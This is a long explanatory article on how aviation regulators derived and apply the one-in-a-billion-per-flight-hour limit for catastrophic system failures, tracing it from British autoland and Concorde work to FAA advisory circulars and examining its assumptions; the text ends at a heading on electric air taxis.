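# The one-in-a-billion-per-flight-hour target for catastrophic failures in aviation: where it came from and what it implies for AI

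## What does the one-in-a-billion figure mean?

Before a new type of airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to satisfy a government regulator that the design is safe. In the United States, that regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The manufacturer must study, among other things, what happens when the airplane's own equipment fails, including the flight controls, hydraulics, electrical power and cockpit displays. Under the FAA's guidance for this study, each kind of equipment failure that could destroy the airplane should happen, on average, no more than roughly once in a billion hours of flying, which engineers write as 10^-9 per flight hour. European regulators use the same scale.

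The figure is a well-known example of a regulator setting a numerical limit on how often a disaster may happen, so it is an obvious model for anyone who wants similar limits on the risks of AI systems. It is easy to misread because it depends on a handful of definitions that people seldom quote with it.

### The regulation and the guidance

The legal requirement is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 25.1309). Part 25 holds the airworthiness standards for transport category airplanes, which include airliners. An old version of the section, reproduced in the FAA's *Equipment systems and installations* (2022) on a page marked as no longer current, required only that manufacturers design equipment "to prevent hazards to the airplane" if it malfunctioned or failed. The FAA established the basis of the modern criteria in 1970 and rewrote them in *System Safety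 Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect on September 26, 2024. Under the new text, each catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from an advisory circular (AC), a document in which the FAA describes a way of complying with a regulation. Section 25.1309 itself gives no number for "extremely improbable", and section 25.4 defines the term only in words, as a failure condition that is not anticipated to occur in the total operational life of all airplanes of a given type. The current circular, AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis*, is dated August 30, 2024, and replaced a version from 1988. The FAA began attaching probabilities to system failures in the first circular in the series, from 1982.

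An advisory circular is not law. The FAA (2015) ordered the staff who write these circulars to use standard wording stating that a circular is not mandatory and describes an acceptable means of compliance, though not the only one, but that anyone who uses that means must follow it in all important respects. So a manufacturer can propose some other way of showing that a condition is extremely improbable. The FAA can also ask for more evidence if it learns of circumstances in which following the circular would not produce a compliant design.

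### Failure conditions and how bad they are

The FAA distinguishes a failure from a failure condition. A failure happens to a part, such as a pump stopping or a sensor sending a wrong value. A failure condition is the state that one or more failures or errors can produce for the airplane, its occupants or other people, given the phase of flight, the weather and other outside events. The one-in-a-billion limit applies to failure conditions, and there are far fewer of those than there are parts that can break. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, an abrupt change in wind that is dangerous near the ground. The software may be complicated, but its possible failures all lead to false alerts, misleading information or no prediction.

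There are few deadly conditions at the level of the whole aircraft. *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021), an article for the International Federation of Airworthiness, gives the examples of an unrecoverable loss of control and the loss or corruption of all cockpit displays while the pilots are flying on instruments.

Engineers classify each failure condition by severity, which determines how improbable they must make it. The FAA sets out the scale as follows.

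| Severity | Typical effects | Allowed probability in words | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | On the order of 10^-3 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work for the crew, distress and possibly injuries to passengers | Remote | On the order of 10^-5 or less |
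| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, serious or fatal injury to a relatively small number of people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | On the order of 10^-7 or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | On the order of 10^-9 or less |

Starting from minor, each step up in severity cuts the allowed probability by a factor of a hundred. The terms in the third column also have definitions in words, which engineers can use without any calculation. A probable condition is expected to occur at least once in the life of each airplane of the type. A remote condition probably won't occur on any given airplane but may occur several times across a number of them, and an extremely remote one may occur a few times in the life of the whole fleet. The number for minor conditions is only for reference,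 and the FAA requires no analysis to support it.

The boundary between catastrophic and hazardous conditions depends partly on judgment. A condition that would cause multiple fatalities, which means two or more in a safety assessment, counts as catastrophic, and so normally does one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. But a hazardous condition may also kill a "relatively small" number of people. During the 2024 rulemaking, Canada's regulator argued that any death at all should make a condition catastrophic. The FAA declined, partly to stay in line with European guidance and industry practice. It also dropped a proposed note that would have defined a small number as one, and said it would continue to let manufacturers judge the number differently depending on the size of the airplane, the number of people aboard and the size of the fleet. A condition that might kill two people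 can therefore be classified as either hazardous or catastrophic, and the allowed probability is a hundred times lower if it is catastrophic.

### How small it is, and what it averages over

Vincent points out that a person who lives to 100 lives for about 876,000 hours. An event with a rate of one per million hours would happen to that person roughly once. At one per billion hours, the event would happen roughly once in 114,000 years, or more than 1,100 such lifetimes.

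No single airplane flies anywhere near a billion hours, but a fleet accumulates hours quickly. Suppose a manufacturer sells 2,000 airplanes of a type and each flies 50,000 hours before retirement. Together they fly 100 million hours, so a failure condition at exactly 10^-9 per hour has about one chance in ten of ever occurring on any of them, which is consistent with the verbal definition. The number and the definition match less well for a type that sells in much larger numbers, because the expected number of failures rises with total hours flown while the limit per hour stays the same.

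The one-in-a-billion figure is an average probability per flight hour, which the FAA defines as the predicted number of times the condition will occur over the entire operating life of all airplanes of the type, divided by their total expected flight hours. In practice, engineers normally calculate the probability of the condition on a typical flight of average length, then divide by the length in hours. If flights average four hours, a probability of four in a billion per flight is one in a billion per hour.

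Some failure conditions can arise only in one phase of flight, such as landing. If designers divided the probability of such a condition by the length of a twelve-hour flight, the hourly figure would be twelve times lower without the landing being any safer. The FAA therefore has them divide the probability per flight by one hour for these conditions, whatever the flight's real length.

An average can also hide flights with higher risk. Some failures are latent, meaning that nothing reveals them when they happen. An airplane with a latent failure may be one more failure away from disaster while the fleet average still looks acceptable. The 2024 rule added a limit for cases where two failures together are catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. Among other things, the manufacturer must show that once the hidden failure has occurred, the remaining probability of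 catastrophe is remote. On the scale above, that means on the order of 10^-5 per hour or less.

The 10^-9 limit is also approximate. The FAA's scale uses the phrase "on the order of" because data on component failure rates are not usually precise enough for accurate estimates. For the two rarest categories, the FAA suggests that a result within a factor of three may qualify, so a calculated 3 × 10^-9 can pass. It also allows for a larger factor case by case.

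### Common misreadings

The figure applies to one failure condition at a time, though people often quote it as an airliner's chance per hour of crashing, or of crashing because something broke. British regulators arrived at it by dividing a total allowance of 10^-7 per hour among an assumed one hundred catastrophic conditions, so the allowance for all of an airplane's systems together is a hundred times larger. In the imaginary fleet above, one condition at its limit would probably never occur, but a hundred conditions at their limits would together produce about ten catastrophes.

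A part that meets the one-in-a-billion target can still be unacceptable, because the ban on catastrophic single failures applies whatever the probability. If a valve's failure alone would bring the airplane down, the design is not allowed, even if an engineer could prove that the valve fails only once in ten billion hours. The FAA tells designers to assume that any single element, component or connection will fail during any one flight, and to make sure the airplane survives. It also defines "single failure" broadly, to include any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent of one another. Losing two hydraulic lines that the same fire could burn through counts as a single failure. The FAA makes a narrow exception for failure modes that any knowledgeable, experienced person would say simply would not occur, but it does not allow anyone to use probability to argue for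 the exception.

This ban on single failures was added to section 25.1309 only in 2024. The earlier wording, preserved in LegalFix's unofficial copy, *Equipment, systems, and installations*, required only that the worst conditions be extremely improbable and lesser ones improbable. But the ban had long been FAA policy. The agency's 1988 circular said that, in general, a condition arising from a single failure could not be accepted as extremely improbable. Not everyone in the industry likes the ban. In the same rulemaking, the FAA asked manufacturers to consider how system failures affect the loads on the airplane's structure. Airbus, Bombardier and the Canadian regulator wanted to leave out single failures that a manufacturer had shown to be extremely improbable, while Boeing wanted to include them. The FAA kept them in because it judged that leaving them out would reduce safety.

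The FAA uses its probability values to evaluate what it calls "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, such as component failures whose rate can be estimated. The values work only in combination with engineering judgment about the design. The FAA writes that they "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". The British regulators did start from an accident rate, but the FAA's statement concerns how it uses the values now.

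A calculated probability of 10^-9 per flight hour does not show compliance by itself. The FAA describes meeting the numerical guidelines as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence". If relevant experience indicates that the failure condition can occur, the calculation does not make the design acceptable. For a very simple and conventional installation, the agency may accept a finding of "extremely improbable" from experienced judgment alone, without a calculation. That judgment is based on the amount of redundancy, how well the redundant channels are isolated from each other, and how the technology has performed in service.

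### What falls outside the figure

The figure covers only failures of the airplane's systems. The British regulators who derived it estimated that these failures caused about a tenth of severe accidents.

Section 25.1309 does not cover the strength of the airframe or the way the airplane flies, for which part 25 has separate requirements. For example, it does not cover an airplane's natural behavior in a stall, but it does cover the system that warns the pilots of a stall. It also covers structural elements that belong to a system. The section generally covers engines, but its probability limits do not apply to an engine rotor that bursts and throws fragments out of its casing. The FAA deals with that hazard through other rules.

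Several of the remaining exclusions exist because the probabilities could not be estimated credibly. The FAA exempted jammed flight controls from the probability limits because it considers numerical probabilities for jams impractical. It also exempted certain evacuation equipment and emergency lighting, because too many factors can lead to an evacuation to estimate the probability of each scenario. In these cases, the agency instead requires particular design features, specific demonstrations, or that the aircraft be able to survive the failure.

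The calculation includes weather only in combination with a failure. If an airplane is designed to fly on instruments, the analysis normally assigns instrument conditions a probability of 1, so engineers can't use the rarity of low cloud to lower the result. For some rarer conditions, the FAA publishes accepted probabilities that manufacturers can multiply into the calculation if the weather and the failure are independent or the analysis accounts for the link between them.

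The analysis assigns no probability to pilot error, because the FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify mistakes by flight crews or maintenance staff. Manufacturers must still consider such mistakes. Where safety depends on the pilots noticing a failure and responding to it, manufacturers must check with pilots, engineers and human factors specialists that the crew will recognize the warning and can reasonably be expected to respond correctly in time. If the review is satisfactory, the analysis assumes that the crew responds correctly. A crew could therefore misread a clear warning and lose the airplane even though the calculated probability of the failure condition was correct.

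## How was the figure worked out, and by whom?

British regulators worked out the 10^-9 limit during the 1960s and early 1970s, first for automatic landing equipment and then for Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner. The FAA adopted the number and published it in 1982 without explaining its origin, which is one reason people often credit the FAA with it.

### The arithmetic

In the 1960s British regulators put the probability of a severe accident, from any cause, at about one per million flight hours, or 10^-6 per hour. They roughly estimated that hazards in the design of the airplane's systems accounted for 10 percent of those accidents, so all the systems together should cause fewer than one per ten million hours, or 10^-7 per hour. They then assumed that an airplane has one hundred catastrophic failure conditions arising from its systems, and gave each an equal share of the 10^-7,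 which is 10^-9 per hour. The FAA gives this account in a historical appendix to its 2024 circular.

Suppose an airline industry flies a million hours a year. At these rates, it would have one severe accident every year and one caused by airplane systems every ten years. A single failure condition exactly at its limit would occur once in a thousand years.

The first two numbers are rough summaries of past accidents, and turning them into a limit took a judgment about what accident rate to tolerate. The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), a group of European regulators that adopted the British method, explained that judgment in their guidance, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*. They thought it reasonable that systems in new designs should not cause serious accidents more often than those in existing airplanes did.

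The JAA also explained why they did not stop at 10^-7. That limit covers all of an airplane's systems together, and nobody can tell whether an airplane meets it until someone has analyzed every system numerically. So the JAA "assumed, arbitrarily" that an airplane has about one hundred conditions that could bring it down.

Safety engineers call this kind of division apportionment. It lets teams work separately. Under a single limit of 10^-7, the engineers designing the hydraulics could not know whether they had done enough until they learned how much of the allowance the flight controls and electrical power had used. With a fixed share for each condition, each team has its own target from the start, and nobody has to add up the total.

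*Systematic Safety* (1982), a book by E. Lloyd and W. Tye that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority published, runs the calculation in the other direction. Lloyd and Tye take the limit of 10^-9 per flight hour as given and suppose that the safety assessment of an aircraft type finds as many as 100 possible catastrophic effects, which makes the total risk 10^-7 per flight hour. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would fly 300,000 hours a year, so one of these effects might occur once in thirty-odd years. Lloyd and Tye consider this close to "virtually never". Ladkin (2024) quotes the passage in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a post to a mailing list on system safety.

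This second justification rests on the idea that a type of airplane should get through its whole life without a catastrophe of this kind, so it doesn't need accident statistics. It assumes a fleet of 100, a size that popular types have since far outgrown. It is also stricter than the American definition of "extremely improbable", which applies to each failure condition by itself. Lloyd and Tye wanted all the catastrophic effects together to be so unlikely that a fleet would virtually never experience one.

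Sources also disagree about the starting accident rate. Vincent puts the worldwide rate in the 1970s at roughly four accidents per million hours, from all causes. On his figures, systems would have caused about four accidents per ten million hours, and regulators who wanted aviation to become safer set a limit of one. So in Vincent's version the 10^-7 target required a fourfold improvement, while in the FAA and JAA versions it only required designers not to make things worse.

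### Automatic landing

Early airworthiness rules contained no failure rates. Tye and Lloyd (1981), in *Is it Safe?*, recall that regulators wrote separate requirements for each class of system, in some engineering detail, and required duplicate or standby equipment in a "somewhat arbitrary fashion" to deal with possible failures. Vincent quotes one such rule, which required designers to guard chain sprockets so that the chain could not jam. These rules worked well enough while systems were simple and self-contained. The electrical system was an early exception, because several other systems depended on it for power.

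Automatic landing made the old approach much harder to apply. The equipment links the autopilot to the flight controls, the throttles and a radio beam from the ground to land the airplane when the pilots can see little or nothing of the runway. British companies led the field in the late 1950s. Bond (2006) reports in the doctoral thesis *Aircraft System Safety* that these companies asked the regulator for reliability requirements they could design to.

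The regulator was the Air Registration Board, which set the airworthiness standards for British civil aircraft and had collected extensive data on the causes of landing accidents. According to Bond, these data showed about one accident per million flying hours from all causes, with system failures contributing 10^-7 per hour, so the Board gave new systems a target of less than 10^-7. If Bond is right, the Board had done the first two steps of the arithmetic before anyone applied them to a whole airplane.

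Lumsden, who worked at the Blind Landing Experimental Unit, a British government research group, from 1966 to 1974, describes in *Autoland Development for the VC10* how Elliott Brothers designed to the target. Elliott supplied the autopilot for the VC10, a British jet airliner, and had to keep the risk of a fatal accident during an automatic landing below one in ten million landings. It installed two autopilots, each with a comparison channel. If an autopilot and its comparison channel disagreed, that autopilot disengaged and the other took over. This arrangement lowered the reliability Elliott needed from each autopilot to a practical level.

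In a simplified calculation, if two autopilots fail independently and each fails once in about 3,000 landings, both will fail on the same landing only once in about ten million. A real analysis also has to allow for faults that the monitoring misses and faults that affect both autopilots. Elliott isolated the autopilots from each other to reduce the risk of shared faults.

In practice the two autopilots were less independent than intended. When the first disconnected, the second was often slightly out of step with it, and the airplane's movement during the changeover made the second disconnect too. These and other unwanted disconnections never became rare enough for landings in the worst visibility. British Airways gave up automatic landing on the VC10 in 1973, though Lumsden thinks one of the main reasons was that the airline seldom needed it on the VC10's routes.

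Lumsden gives the Board's target per landing, and Bond gives it per flying hour. If flights average four hours, one fatal accident in ten million landings is one in forty million flight hours, which is four times stricter than 10^-7 per hour. Neither writer explains how a target for one maneuver became a target for every hour in the air. Some contemporary evidence supports Vincent's belief that the Board was asking for an improvement. *The necessity for all weather operations*, from the period when VC10s were practicing automatic landings in good visibility, gives the target as one in ten million and calls this "a higher level than yet attained".

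For most of the 1960s these requirements were rather informal. Tait (1994), in *Reliability, safety and civil aviation*, dates the first issue of the Board's Paper 367, *Airworthiness Requirements for Auto-flare and Automatic Landing*, to November 1961. Seven years later, Mayes (1968), in *Autolanding and Safety*, wrote that the rules on blind landing were still not in the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements, the country's official code, and existed only as technical notes and working drafts. Mayes, who worked for Smiths Industries, put this down to the Board's reluctance to invent arbitrary rules for so new an operation.

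### Concorde and the division by one hundred

Concorde's manufacturers, the British Aircraft Corporation and Aérospatiale, realized early in the program that such an advanced airplane needed much more analysis than earlier ones. Bond writes that they drew on the methods of NASA, the American space agency, which was systematically studying how the parts of its spacecraft could fail and what would happen if they did. He says NASA did not assign probabilities to those failures, so the Concorde team went to the Air Registration Board to work out requirements. This is not quite consistent with his statement a page earlier that the idea of comparing failure probabilities with acceptable levels of risk came from NASA's moon program.

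Tait lists two documents that followed in 1969. In January the Board issued Paper 484, *Proposed Method for Assessment of Airworthiness of Systems*. The first issue of TSS (*Transport Supersonique*) Standard 1-1 came out in July. This part of the Concorde standard dealt with airworthiness objectives and the analysis of systems.

According to the FAA, the Concorde standard sorted hazards into minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic, the categories still used today. Regulators described the permitted probability for each category in words and gave numbers for all but catastrophic. They left that number out because no single failure, however improbable, should be able to cause a catastrophe. They did limit the combined probability of all catastrophic conditions to 10^-7 per hour. In the FAA's account, the regulators realized during Concorde's certification that adding up every hazard was onerous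 and somewhat impractical, so they divided the total by one hundred in the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements.

Bond dates the division earlier, to the early design of Concorde. He writes that the team assumed the airplane would have about one hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and therefore aimed to keep the probability of each below 10^-9.

Both accounts call for caution. Sharing an allowance among a hundred conditions leaves the total unchanged, so Bond is wrong to describe the step from 10^-7 to 10^-9 as a hundredfold improvement in safety levels. The FAA states in the same appendix that the values in its 1988 circular matched those in both the British requirements and the Concorde standard, and that today's values are the ones "derived for the Concorde program". Both statements are hard to reconcile with a Concorde standard that had no number for catastrophic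 conditions.

Both accounts could be partly right. Tait lists an edition of the British requirements from November 1971, more than two years after the Concorde standard, and Concorde did not begin airline service until 1976. The engineers may have used one hundred as a working assumption on Concorde before the regulators wrote it into the general code, even if it never appeared in the 1969 standard, but this is only a guess. Bond wrote 37 years after that standard and the FAA 55 years after it, so the text of the 1969 and 1971 documents would be better evidence than either account.

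Writers also differ on what the hundred represents. Bond describes it as roughly the number of catastrophic conditions Concorde's designers expected it to have, and Vincent as the number in a typical large aircraft. The FAA writes that British regulators assumed there were no more than one hundred. The JAA's word "arbitrarily" seems the most accurate, since none of these writers reports that anyone first counted the conditions on a real airplane.

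The Air Registration Board issued the papers of 1961 and 1969, and Tait names it as the publisher of the 1971 requirements too. The Civil Aviation Authority took over in 1972, but the FAA credits the work of the 1960s to the "British Civil Aviation Authority". Bond also uses the newer name throughout, after noting that the Board later became the Authority.

The method spread from Britain to the rest of Europe. European authorities were then writing a joint code, JAR-25, and Bond reports that they took the American part 25 as their starting point. So the structure of the regulations came from the United States, while the numbers in the guidance came from Britain. The Civil Aviation Authority published Change 3 of the joint code on behalf of the European authorities in December 1976. The JAA's guidance on systems, the AMJ that contains the word "arbitrarily", accompanied paragraph 25.1309 of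 this code. Its successor is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's AMC 25.1309.

### How the number reached the FAA

The table below puts the British and European documents in order with the American ones.

| Date | Document | Place in the history |
|---|---|---|
| November 1961 | Air Registration Board, Paper 367 | Requirements for automatic landing |
| January 1969 | Air Registration Board, Paper 484 | Proposed method for assessing systems |
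| July 1969 | TSS Standard 1-1 | Objectives and severity categories for Concorde |
| 1970 | Amendment 25-23 to the US regulations | Probability terms in the rule, without numbers |
| November 1971 | British Civil Airworthiness Requirements, Section D, Issue 10 | General British code for airplanes |
| December 1976 | JAR-25, Change 3 | Joint European code |
| September 1982 | AC 25.1309-1 | First FAA circular in the series, with 10^-9 |
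| June 1988 | AC 25.1309-1A | Same number, new definition in words |
| 2002 | "Arsenal" draft | Revised guidance that the FAA did not issue |
| August 2024 | AC 25.1309-1B | Same number, with credit to the British |

The United States put "extremely improbable" into its regulation before publishing a number for it. According to the FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982), the first circular in the series, the agency had for years evaluated systems against a "single fault" criterion. Despite its name, the criterion also required analysts to consider hidden faults and faults that followed from the first one. As systems became more complex and more critical to safety, the agency revised the rule in 1970 to make manufacturers consider multiple faults, including faults in separate systems whose simultaneous loss would endanger the airplane. The same revision, Amendment 25-23, introduced the probability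 terms.

For the next twelve years the FAA published no circular in this series defining those terms in numbers. But Bond reports that two American manufacturers, Boeing with the 747 and Douglas with the DC-10, had started to follow methods of analysis similar to Concorde's.

The FAA published numbers in a circular in September 1982, explaining why it wanted them but not how it had chosen them. It wanted to reduce disagreement about what the words in the regulation meant, and it described the numbers as overlapping goals because probability estimates are inexact. It defined a probable event as one with a probability on the order of 10^-5 or greater, an improbable one as 10^-5 or less, and an extremely improbable one as 10^-9 or less. The circular does not mention an accident rate, the 10 percent or the hundred conditions. It recommended a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handbook on fault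 trees for readers new to this kind of analysis, and a military handbook for the failure rates of electronic parts.

The FAA writes in the 2024 appendix that it first adopted the intent of the British guidance on systems in the 1982 circular, and that the probabilities and the way of applying them were mostly the same as the British ones. The categories looked different because the agency had sorted the airplane's functions instead of the hazards. Its "non-essential" functions corresponded to the British minor category, "essential" to both major and hazardous, and "critical" to catastrophic.

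Because the American scheme merged two British categories, a single class covered every probability between 10^-5 and 10^-9, a ten-thousandfold range. In its 1982 circular, the FAA therefore told manufacturers to agree with it on an acceptable probability within that range for each failure condition. The British scale had a separate category for hazardous conditions, which the JAA kept when it and the FAA aligned their guidance in the 1980s. The FAA left that category out again in 1988, but included a more severe kind of major condition that served much the same purpose.

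The agency did change the wording of the definition. In 1982 an extremely improbable event was one so unlikely that engineers did not have to assume it would ever occur, unless they judged otherwise. In 1988 the agency adopted essentially today's definition, which is based on the whole operational life of all aircraft of a type and is close to what Lloyd and Tye had in mind.

The FAA came closer to explaining the figure in its 1988 circular. It wrote that the criteria had become commonly accepted and were based on historical data about accidents and hazardous incidents to which failures had contributed. It did not identify the data or say who had derived the number from them. Someone who read only the American documents could not have reconstructed the derivation.

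In the 2024 discussion that Ladkin joined, Phil Koopman, an American specialist in software safety, had read the definition in the 1988 circular and guessed that someone had made a rough calculation from the number of aircraft of a popular type, the hours they fly each day and the life of an airframe. He thought the calculation might also assume perhaps ten failure conditions, but warned that he might be misremembering and did not know whether anyone had written it down. Ladkin answered with the passage from Lloyd and Tye. Koopman's guess was reasonable and quite close to their second justification, but his number of failure conditions was off by a factor of ten and he left out the accident record.

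The next revision after 1988 took 36 years. In a letter dated August 13, 2002, the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee, through which industry advises the FAA, sent the agency a working group's report on section 25.1309 (ARAC, 2002). The FAA did not issue the draft circular that came out of this work, known as the "Arsenal" draft, but manufacturers could still propose its methods. Sassofia (2023), a training company, writes that Boeing referred to the draft when it certified the 787 between 2004 and 2009. According to Sassofia, the new scheme split the major category in two and recognized conditions with no effect on safety. It also defined a catastrophic condition as one that causes multiple deaths, rather than as one that prevents continued safe flight and landing.

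The FAA did not propose a matching change to the regulation until December 2022, and it issued the rule and the new circular in August 2024. None of these revisions changed the 10^-9 figure.

In the 2024 appendix, the FAA writes that its guidance on using these numbers has not changed since the 1970s, although the first circular in the series dates from 1982. Perhaps its staff were already applying the British values before then. The British calculated 10^-9 from accident data, but the FAA now justifies keeping it by how airplanes have performed in service. It says that airplanes designed under the whole approach, which combines the numbers with fail-safe design and engineering judgment, have proved acceptably safe.

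## Were the assumptions behind the figure sound?

The British calculation used the accident rate, the 10 percent share and a count of one hundred conditions. It also assumed that the conditions could have equal allowances and that adding their risks gives the total risk. Some rough evidence supported the first two numbers, but no regulator has described any for the hundred. The addition is mathematically sound, but it leaves out some risks.

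### The accident rate and the flight hour

The JAA put the starting rate at "approximately 1 per million hours", and the FAA uses the phrase "on the order of". Vincent's figure for the 1970s is four times as high. He counts accidents worldwide from all causes, while the JAA counted serious accidents with "operational and airframe-related causes", so different definitions may explain some of the gap. At four per million hours, and if new designs did not have to improve on old ones, the limit for each condition would be 4 × 10^-9. That is just outside the factor of three that the FAA now tolerates.

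The calculation bases the limit on the accident record of existing airplanes. If regulators repeated it every time that record improved, the limit would keep getting stricter, and an accident rate ten times lower would bring it to 10^-10. They did the calculation only once, so today's limit still reflects the accident record of that time.

Counting risk by the hour is a less obvious assumption. A passenger making a particular trip cares about the risk per mile. MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability*, an essay on a mathematics website, justifies the use of hours on the grounds that large airliners all cruise at about 550 miles per hour, so hours and miles are roughly proportional and one hourly limit suits them all. This reasoning doesn't fit Concorde, which cruised more than twice as fast. At the same hourly risk, its passengers would have faced less than half the risk per mile. It fits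 slow aircraft even worse, because their passengers spend more hours in the air to cover the same distance.

Hours are also a poor measure for equipment that matters only around takeoff. MathPages compares two systems on an airplane whose flights average ten hours. One has a catastrophic failure rate of 10^-9 per hour throughout the flight, and the other has a rate of 2 × 10^-8 per hour for the first half hour and zero afterwards. Both have the same probability of failing per flight, so both just meet the limit. If flights average two hours, the first system still meets the limit but the second exceeds it fivefold, because the fleet makes five times as many takeoffs in the same number of hours.

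MathPages uses the averaging method from the "Arsenal" draft of 2002. The FAA now divides the probability per flight by one hour when a condition can arise only in one phase of flight. By the FAA's current method, the second system has a probability of 10^-8 on both airplanes and misses the target on both. The choice of method alone changes the result by a factor of ten on the longer flights.

### The 10 percent share

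The British share was a rough estimate. The FAA later used about 10 percent for small private airplanes too, citing accident databases. The same share for airliners and single-engine private airplanes would be something of a coincidence, so 10 percent is probably a round number in both cases.

Because the limit is based on the past record, it is, oddly, looser if systems caused a larger share of past accidents. If systems had caused 20 percent of accidents in the 1960s, the limit would be 2 × 10^-9, and designers could let new systems fail twice as often because the old ones had been worse.

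A fixed share also ignores accidents that a system prevents. Suppose a new automatic system would cause two accidents in ten million hours but prevent five that pilots would otherwise have caused. Installing it would make flying safer, yet it would cause twice as many accidents as are allowed for all of the airplane's systems together. The FAA's stated aim in attaching probabilities to failures was only to ensure that the growing number of safety-critical systems did not make a catastrophic accident more likely.

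### One hundred equal shares

The count of one hundred, which the JAA called arbitrary, also depends on how finely engineers divide up the failures. One engineer might treat the loss of all cockpit displays and the appearance of false information on all of them as two conditions, while another treats them as one. The first engineer allows the displays twice the probability of catastrophic failure for the same design.

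Each new safety-critical function tends to add new ways to lose the airplane, but the limit for each catastrophic condition stays the same. An airplane with 1,000 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, would have a total catastrophic failure rate of 10^-6 per hour. Its systems alone would cause severe accidents at the rate the British estimate gave for all causes combined. Keeping the total at 10^-7 would require a limit of 10^-10 for each condition.

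Dividing the allowance equally is convenient, but some conditions are much harder to prevent than others. Suppose that on one airplane, ten of the hundred conditions have a probability of 5 × 10^-9 per hour and the other ninety have 10^-10. The total is about 6 × 10^-8, which is within the allowance, but each of the ten hard conditions exceeds the limit. A second airplane with all one hundred conditions at 10^-9 passes, though its total risk is about 70 percent higher. A limit on each condition can therefore reject the safer of two airplanes. Regulators accepted this disadvantage so that they would not have to check the total.

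The FAA's tolerance allows an even higher total. If all one hundred conditions came out at 3 × 10^-9 and the agency accepted each as "on the order of" 10^-9, the total would be 3 × 10^-7.

### Adding the conditions together

Adding the probabilities of several events overstates the chance that at least one of them happens, because the sum double-counts the cases where two happen together. For events this rare the difference is negligible. With a hundred independent conditions at 10^-9 each, the sum is too high by about one part in twenty million. If some conditions tend to occur together, the sum overstates the risk by more, but it never understates it.

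The sum covers only catastrophic conditions that somebody has identified. It also leaves out hazardous conditions, some of which will presumably end in a crash. If, for illustration, an airplane had a hundred hazardous conditions, each at the limit of 10^-7 per hour, and one in a hundred occurrences led to a crash, they would add another 10^-7 per hour and double the total. The British gave the whole allowance to catastrophic conditions, leaving none for these crashes.

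### How far the answer moves

The calculation uses only multiplication and division, so an error in any input makes the limit wrong by the same factor. The table shows the effect of changing the inputs.

| Accident rate per hour | Share due to systems | Catastrophic conditions | Limit for each condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 10% | 100 | 10^-9 (the British figures) |
| 4 × 10^-6 | 10% | 100 | 4 × 10^-9 |
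| 10^-7 | 10% | 100 | 10^-10 |
| 10^-6 | 20% | 100 | 2 × 10^-9 |
| 10^-6 | 10% | 10 | 10^-8 |
| 10^-6 | 10% | 1,000 | 10^-10 |
| 10^-7 | 10% | 1,000 | 10^-11 |

If each of the three inputs were wrong by a factor of three, and all the errors pushed the same way, the limit would be wrong by a factor of 27. More likely, some of the errors would cancel out. Still, a careful analyst could have used these inputs to defend any limit from about 10^-8 to 10^-10.

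### A fleet of a thousand airplanes

If a manufacturer sells 1,000 airplanes of one type and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet will fly 90 million hours. A single failure condition at the one-in-a-billion limit then has about a 9 percent chance of ever happening.

With one hundred conditions at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes is nine, or roughly one every three years. The chance that the fleet retires without any is about one in 8,000. Each condition on the list probably won't happen, but several of them almost certainly will.

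This imaginary type would still satisfy the numerical guideline, but it would be too dangerous to fly on, so real designs have to do much better than the limit on most conditions. The one hundred conditions would have to average 10^-11 per hour to be as unlikely together as a single condition at the limit. A less demanding design might have ten conditions at the limit and ninety at 10^-11. Over the life of the fleet, 0.9 expected catastrophes would come from the ten and only 0.08 from the ninety, so almost all the risk would come from the few conditions that designers could not push far below the limit.

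The fleet of one type is also a narrower standard than the FAA intended. According to its 2024 circular, the agency meant "extremely improbable" to describe a condition so unlikely that nobody expects it on any transport airplane the rule covers, whatever its type. But the FAA certifies one type at a time, so in practice it asks the manufacturer for a "sufficiently conservative showing" covering that type alone. If ten types each had a fleet like the one above and a similar condition at the limit, the condition would probably occur in at least one of those fleets.

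### Small airplanes

The FAA has also used the British method for small airplanes, with different inputs. In AC 23.1309-1E, from November 2011, the FAA began with single-engine airplanes under 6,000 pounds. Failures that might be catastrophic in private airplanes had mostly involved the main flight instruments in poor visibility, so the agency used the rate of fatal accidents in restricted visibility, about 10^-4 per hour. It attributed 10 percent of these to systems and assumed about ten catastrophic conditions, which gave a limit of 10^-6 per hour for each.

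This limit is a thousand times looser than the one for airliners. A factor of a hundred comes from the worse accident record, and a factor of ten comes from assuming ten failure conditions instead of a hundred. The FAA attributes the number ten to "past service history" but still describes it as an assumption.

The FAA made the limits stricter for larger and more complex airplanes:

| Class | Typical airplane | Limit for each catastrophic condition |
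|---|---|---|
| I | One piston engine, 6,000 pounds or less | 10^-6 |
| II | Several engines or a turbine engine, 6,000 pounds or less | 10^-7 |
| III | More than 6,000 pounds | 10^-8 |
| IV | Commuter airplanes | 10^-9 |

The FAA works through the arithmetic only for Class I. It says heavier airplanes have a lower limit because they have fewer fatal accidents. If Class IV airplanes also had ten catastrophic failure conditions, and system failures also caused 10 percent of their accidents, a limit of 10^-9 would imply a starting accident rate of 10^-7 per hour, a tenth of the British figure for airliners. It seems more likely that the FAA assumed more conditions for that class or borrowed the airliner limit. The agency says the limits also draw on systems analyses and engineering judgment.

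The FAA does not treat the number of catastrophic conditions as fixed for small airplanes. A higher-performance airplane with complex systems and "considerably more than 10" catastrophic conditions may need a stricter limit and may fall between two classes. The ban on catastrophic single failures applies in all four classes.

### Electric air taxis

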